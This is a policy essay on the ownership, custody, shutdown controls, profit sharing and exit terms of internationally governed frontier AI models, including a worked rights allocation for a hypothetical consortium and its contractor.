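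The arrangement companies like best, in which they own the technology and license it to the government, leaves the project most dependent on them. The Maven Smart System, which the US military uses to choose targets, is a current example. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) reports that taxpayers paid for its development, but Palantir owns it and licenses it to the military and US allies. The article also reports that months after the Defense Department blacklisted Anthropic, it was still unclear whether the department had found an adequate replacement for Claude.

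A project could reduce this risk by licensing models from two companies, or by having an independent agent hold the code in case the supplier failed. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* goes further and argues that a conflict like Anthropic's "does not arise when the government controls the weights". This is true of a dispute over how to use the current model, but the government would still need somebody to build the next one. In a joint project, the member states could also end up disagreeing with each other about permitted uses, instead of with the company.

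### Who could copy, change or stop the model?

Sole custody should protect best against theft because it keeps the number of copies low. A single store of weights would attract capable spy agencies, but a single site can also afford better guards, isolated networks and staff checks than a dozen smaller ones. However, encryption mainly protects the weights in storage. To run the model, a data centre has to decrypt them, and whoever controls the building might then be able to copy them. Protecting the weights during use would require both secure hardware and an agreement among states.

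Under Forethought's two-thirds rule, six of the nine founders could unlock the weights without the United States, even though it would hold 52% of the votes. Any four founders could keep the weights locked. This protects against one powerful member, but it also means four founders could delay urgent work on a faulty model.

Whoever owns a model, retraining it or shutting it down requires access to the machines. If a company owns the model, the project could require the company to change or stop it, and governments could enforce this through regulation. This could be slow, because the company could contest an order while the model kept running.

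Forethought proposes installing kill switches in the project's data centres that the leaders of every founding state could reach, but it leaves open whether one leader could use them alone. If one could, any member could interrupt everyone's service. If all nine had to agree, a member that had seized a data centre could block its shutdown. It would be better to let any two or three founders order a short shutdown and require a wider vote to extend it.

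Open release removes these powers altogether. As *Who Can Say No?* (2026) points out, once weights are public there is no company in which to place a supervisor. Open models address dependence well, since nobody can withdraw them from users, but this also makes a dangerous model impossible to recall.

### Who would gain the money and the power?

If companies own the results, the profits go to their shareholders. Wide international shareholding would spread those profits beyond the host country, but not to people who cannot afford shares. Supporters of company ownership can reply that governments may still tax the profits and redistribute them. That would most benefit the state where the company pays tax, and poorer countries would depend on that state's generosity.

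Forethought's treaty writes the shares down in advance. Suppose the project paid out $100 billion in profit and 160 countries qualified as being "in good standing", meaning mainly that they had not trained frontier models without permission or attacked members:

| Recipient | Share of profit | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | $52 billion |
| The other eight founders together | 15% | $15 billion |
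| Later investors, including companies | 23% | $23 billion |
| Countries in good standing, split equally | 5% | $5 billion, or about $31 million each |
| Countries in good standing, split by population | 5% | $5 billion, or $50 million for a country with 1% of the group's population |

The smaller sums would not make up for much lost work if AI replaced a large part of a country's labour force, but they would be more dependable than a vague promise to share benefits equitably. MAGIC's plan to give away scientific results could help more, because a cure costs almost nothing to share once someone has found it.

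Project ownership also creates a new concentration of power. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a successful global project could become powerful relative to any single member state. Forethought shares the concern, but thinks a coalition of democracies is less likely to become authoritarian than one country acting alone, because the members will demand checks on one another.

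The proposed voting rules provide only some of those checks. With 52% of the votes, the United States could decide ordinary matters alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or publish its weights, require two-thirds of the votes. If every share carried a vote, the nine founders would have 67%, barely enough, so the United States would need the support of nearly all the other founders or some later members. But shares held by companies carry no votes, so if companies bought most of the stock on offer, the United States would need fewer allies.

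Splitting ownership distributes power more widely, provided that no single party controls access to the shared base model. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that if partners pool their computing power to train a model and someone then restricts access to the weights, the partners have shared the work but not the power. National versions partly solve this problem, since a state that can adapt a model has more say over what its citizens use. But a state that needs permission to run the base model also needs that permission to run its own version.

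### When a state or company leaves

If a company owns the model, it takes the model when it leaves, and the project keeps whatever its licence allows. A sale of the company could have much the same effect. Tan and colleagues point to the Finnish AI company Silo, which had used publicly supported supercomputers before the American chipmaker AMD bought it. A project can guard against this with a clause that gives it extra rights, such as a copy of the weights, if the company gets a new owner.

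Project ownership makes a company's departure easier to handle but a state's departure harder. If the state takes a full copy of the weights, it could hand them to anyone, and other members may leave once they know they can keep the model. If it takes nothing, it has helped pay for a technology it can no longer use. Letting the state use the existing model for a fixed period is a reasonable compromise, though this would do little for a state that left because it did not trust the others.

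A host state can also end its partners' access without leaving the project. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to force a shutdown of Anthropic's model Fable 5 (Leicht, *The Moonshot*, 2026). By Leicht's account, the government acted for domestic reasons and did not seriously consider the effect on allies who lost access. Placing half the computing power outside the United States, as Forethought suggests, would help only if those data centres could run the model without American approval.

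Under sole custody, each departure also makes it harder for the remaining members to reach the number needed for consent. If four of Forethought's nine founders left and took their parts of the key, the remaining five could never reach the required six. Whenever a member left, the project would need to issue new parts before that member stopped cooperating.

### When a right to disclose becomes dangerous

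US data rights rest on the assumption that wider disclosure mostly helps the buyer, for instance by letting rival manufacturers bid. That assumption is more likely to hold for a radar's drawings than for model weights. A thief can run stolen weights without building a factory, and may be able to remove the model's safety restrictions by fine-tuning it.

Both unlimited rights and government purpose rights let the government give the weights to other companies, and each additional holder creates another chance of theft. Suppose every organisation with a copy has an independent 2% chance of losing it in a given year. The chance of at least one theft among *n* holders is:

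1 − 0.98ⁿ

The risk is 2% with one holder, about 10% with five, and about 33% with twenty. These figures are invented, and real risks would differ between organisations, but they show why a licence that suits a competitive market can be a poor choice for a dangerous model.

The best reply is that a government with unlimited rights doesn't have to disclose the file, and export controls or secrecy rules may forbid disclosure even where the licence allows it. That may be enough when one careful government holds the rights. But in a joint project, several states might hold them, and one state's careless disclosure would undo the precautions of all the others. A later government could also judge the risk differently.

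The standard conversion of government purpose rights into unlimited rights after five years makes this worse, because it happens regardless of what the model can do. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon can still do so after a better model appears.

Old models may also become less dangerous if defences improve, and keeping a model secret achieves little if a comparable one is already public. A project should therefore widen access after a safety review rather than on a fixed date. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) supports openness where people can manage the risks responsibly, and the three stages in *Building CERN for AI* follow the same principle.

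A contract can keep most of the benefits of competition by allowing other companies to work on the weights but not to possess them. A second company could send engineers to the project's secure site to test, retrain or repair the model without taking a copy away. The project could also give bidders the model's test results and technical interfaces so they could offer a replacement. This would be slower and less convenient than sending out the weights, and some companies would decline to work under those conditions. If the model were safe to publish, the added security would not justify these drawbacks.

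### A worked allocation

Suppose eight states form a consortium called Meridian and hire Larkfield as the main contractor. Larkfield brings its earlier base model and training code. The states provide the money, the computing power and some engineers, and together they train a new base model from scratch. Meridian might divide the rights as follows, with the entries most likely to cause a dispute marked as contested:

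| Asset | Title | Permitted use | Custody | On exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larkfield's earlier model and code | Larkfield | Meridian's work only, including by a replacement contractor (contested) | Encrypted copies at Meridian's sites | If Larkfield leaves, Meridian's licence lasts three more years |
| New training code | Meridian (contested) | Meridian's contractors for its work; Larkfield for any lawful purpose | Meridian, with a copy at Larkfield | Larkfield keeps its copy; a departing state gets none |
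| New base weights and checkpoints | Meridian | Public services in member states; Larkfield may sell access for three years (contested) | Meridian's sites; six states must approve any copy | A departing state keeps access to the latest model for two years; Larkfield's sales end if it leaves |
| National adaptations | The state that paid | Whatever that state chooses, within shared safety rules | Meridian's sites | The state takes its add-on file but not the base (contested) |
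| Members' training data | Whoever supplied it | Training Meridian's models | Supplier or Meridian | No use in new models; existing models stay as they are (contested) |
| Test results | Meridian | Open to all members; published unless dangerous | Shared archive | Everyone keeps existing copies |
| Patents | The inventor's employer | Free for members' public work; paid licences for others | Public record | Existing licences continue |
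| Written know-how | Meridian | Meridian's contractors, in confidence | Secure reading rooms | A replacement contractor gets access |
| Unwritten know-how | Nobody | Whatever confidentiality duties allow | Employees' memories | Leaves with the people |

Larkfield would object most strongly to letting a competitor use its earlier code. Meridian would answer that it cannot replace Larkfield without that code, because the new training code depends on it. They could agree that a replacement firm may use the earlier code only if Larkfield leaves or seriously breaches the contract, only at Meridian's sites, and only for a fee. Larkfield might still worry about what the competitor's engineers would learn.

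Meridian would do better to compromise on title to the new training code. Larkfield will have mixed that code with its own, and separating the two could take years of argument. A permanent licence that Meridian can extend to other contractors would give it nearly everything it needs. It should insist that the licence survive a sale of Larkfield.

The weights are different because title helps Meridian control future copies, especially if copyright does not protect the weights. Larkfield would say that the model exists only because of Larkfield's methods and staff. It has a three-year right to sell access in recognition of this, and that period could cover most of the model's commercial life. The states might therefore ask for a share of the revenue, but they should not give Larkfield a copy of the weights in return, because it can sell access through Meridian's servers.

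A departing state could fairly argue that it paid for a working national model and should leave with one, not just an add-on file. The other states could reply that a full copy would put the weights permanently outside their joint control. Two years of continued access gives the departing state time to adapt its training examples to another model, so it should also be free to take them.

A state that leaves may also want its hospital records removed from Meridian's models, but the only reliable way to do that is to retrain the models without them. The consortium should tell members this before they contribute sensitive data.

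### How know-how gets past the table

Even if everyone signed these terms, staff would take the most valuable results with them when they left, in the form of what they had learned. Larkfield's engineers could use that knowledge to train its next private model more cheaply, without copying any files. Engineers on loan from the member states would learn some of the same things, and a state that left Meridian could assign its own engineers to a project of its own.

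Confidentiality agreements cover specific secrets better than general judgement. An engineer who knows that a method fails will avoid it, and a former employer would struggle to prove why. MAGIC's ban on working for similar projects would be stricter, but it might put off the people the project most needs and would be hard to enforce in California. Meridian could divide the work so that each person knew only part of it, which would reduce leaks but also slow the project and make Larkfield harder to replace.

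A ban on outside training would make leaked know-how less useful. Forethought's treaty would require members to get approval before training a model with more than 10²⁷ computing operations. However, departing staff would know better methods, which let developers reach the same ability with less computing. The limit would therefore have to fall as knowledge spread. The treaty allows this, but members with their own AI companies might resist it.

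Meridian should therefore assume that Larkfield will use much of what it learns, and charge for that use at the start. It could ask for access to Larkfield's next two models at a fixed price, or for a lower fee on the current contract. Larkfield would probably prefer either option to promising not to use what it learns, because its engineers could not keep that promise.
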